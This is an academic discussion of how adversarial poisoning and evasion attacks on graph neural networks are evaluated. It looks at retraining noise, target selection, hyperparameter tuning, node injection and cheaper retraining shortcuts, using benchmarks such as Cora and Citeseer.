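Suppose two models trained on the same clean graph each classify 800 of 1,000 nodes correctly, but each gets 50 right that the other gets wrong. If a researcher tests the second model on only the 800 nodes that the first got right, it misclassifies 50 of them. This gives a "misclassification rate after retraining" of 6.25%, even though the models are equally accurate and the graph was not attacked.

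On the two heterophilic graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, Nettack's rate against RUNG never exceeded 1.6% with fixed models. After retraining, it was 6.5–6.9% on Squirrel and 6.7–7.5% on Chameleon, whether Nettack made one change or five. If the changes were causing these errors, five should do more harm than one. Also, ten of the 50 targets are the correctly classified nodes with the smallest margins, which are the most likely to flip when the weights shift a little.

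Training noise could also explain part of the rise on homophilic graphs. On Cora, retraining added 5.9 points to Nettack's average rate on undefended models, but it also added 2.9 points to the rate for L¹D-RND, which is not designed to exploit training. The comparison is rough because L¹D-RND's changes can still harm training by accident. The effect also seems to vary in size, since RUNG's rates barely moved on Cora or Citeseer.

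The published procedure has no control to measure how much of the rise is noise. Adding one would require no extra training, because each split already has three models trained on the same clean graph. A researcher could take the targets chosen for one model and count how many the other two get wrong. The three models would need different random seeds, because retraining on the same graph with the same seed could reproduce the first model.

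### Target choice and model settings

Choosing different targets changed the results about twice as much as retraining did. Earlier studies often targeted nodes with large margins, nodes with small margins and random nodes. Ngo and colleagues added groups of nodes with the most and the fewest links.

This lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average, whereas retraining raised Nettack's rate by 4.7 points. The average drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed, where one attack's rate fell by 26 points. Results from two studies that both retrain their models can therefore differ more than the poisoning and evasion results within one study, just because the two studies attack different nodes.

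The victim's settings also matter. Ngo and colleagues compared models with fixed settings to models tuned on the validation set. The attacks' misclassification rates differed by 5.2 points on average, with tuning raising some and lowering others. On Cora and Citeseer, tuning made GIN, an undefended GNN, about 6 points more vulnerable to SGA when the model was not retrained, but about 15 points more vulnerable when it was.

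Tuning takes a lot of computation, because the search for a GCN covers 2,187 configurations on every split. Ngo and colleagues tune on the clean graph and keep those settings when they retrain, but a real owner might tune again on the poisoned graph. Repeating the GCN search for all 750 retrainings would take 1.6 million training runs for a single result. Keeping the old settings avoids this, but it leaves open whether new settings would repair the damage or whether the poisoned graph would lead the owner to choose worse ones.

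### Do the results apply to node injection?

None of these experiments adds nodes, so their figures don't show how retraining would affect an injection attack. One fake node adds a feature vector and often several links, while Nettack's smallest attack changes one link. Labelled fake nodes, as in NIPA, also add terms to the training loss.

Most injection studies test attacks in only one setting. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, focuses on evasion. Its attack uses one fake node to make the model assign a target node to a class the attacker chooses.

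Evasion tests take less computation than poisoning tests, and there is another reason to prefer them. Chen and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, object that poisoning tests lack a workable definition of an unnoticeable change.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because it tests injection in both settings. None of their three attacks became clearly stronger after retraining, whereas Nettack did.

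The difference may come partly from how the two studies measure damage. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy across the graph, including nodes that the original model got wrong, so random changes between training runs can correct errors as well as create them. These effects tend to cancel out.

The attacks also differ in scale. A retrained model can partly adapt to the widespread feature shift caused by 5% fake nodes, but it may not adapt to one link added beside a single target. Testing targeted and untargeted injection on the same models, with a clean retraining control, would separate these explanations.

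### Cheaper ways to retrain

Researchers can reduce the number of retrainings, but each shortcut can hide something.

Using 10 targets instead of 50 reduces the number of retrainings from 750 to 150. If an attack's true success rate is 30%, the standard error for a single model rises from about 6.5 percentage points to 14.5. Ten targets also leave only two in each of the five groups that Ngo and colleagues use, too few to show whether high-degree nodes resist the attack. Keeping all 50 targets and repeating the training fewer times would usually be a better way to reduce computation, because each target already has its own retraining and averaging over the targets reduces some of the noise.

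A researcher could also attack all 50 targets in one graph and retrain once for all of them, instead of once per target. This cuts the number of retrainings from 750 to 15, but it tests a much larger attack. With AFGSM's budget of ten fake nodes and 20 links per target, the attacker would add 1,000 links and 500 fake nodes to Cora, or 18% of its original number of nodes. Training on a graph altered this heavily could greatly overstate how much an attack on one target affects the weights. The attacks could also help or hinder each other.

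Attacking the targets in groups of five is a compromise that takes 150 retrainings. Choosing targets far apart in the graph reduces direct interference between the attacks, but the attacks still influence the same weights. The issue doesn't arise for untargeted attacks, because there is only one attacked graph.

A warm start begins with the clean model's weights and briefly continues training on the attacked graph. If full training takes 200 passes through the data and a warm start takes 20, the warm start needs a tenth of the computation. It also reduces noise, because every attack starts from the same weights. But a short warm start may leave the model too close to the old one. In the earlier threshold example, moving the threshold only a quarter of the way would give the wrong result for the first two injections, missing the recovery in one case and the delayed damage in the other.

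If a model's owner updates it with a few training passes each week, a warm start is the realistic test, rather than training from scratch. A researcher who uses a warm start as a substitute for full retraining should check some of the results against models trained from scratch.

Another option is to test every attack on fixed models first and retrain only for the strongest. With the KDD Cup numbers, retraining 12 defences for the three best attacks takes 36 runs instead of 336. This works if the attacks rank similarly in both settings. It would drop any attack that works mainly through training, since such an attack looks weak against a fixed model. Adding a few randomly chosen attacks to the retraining stage would give some chance of catching such an attack, and each would add 12 runs.
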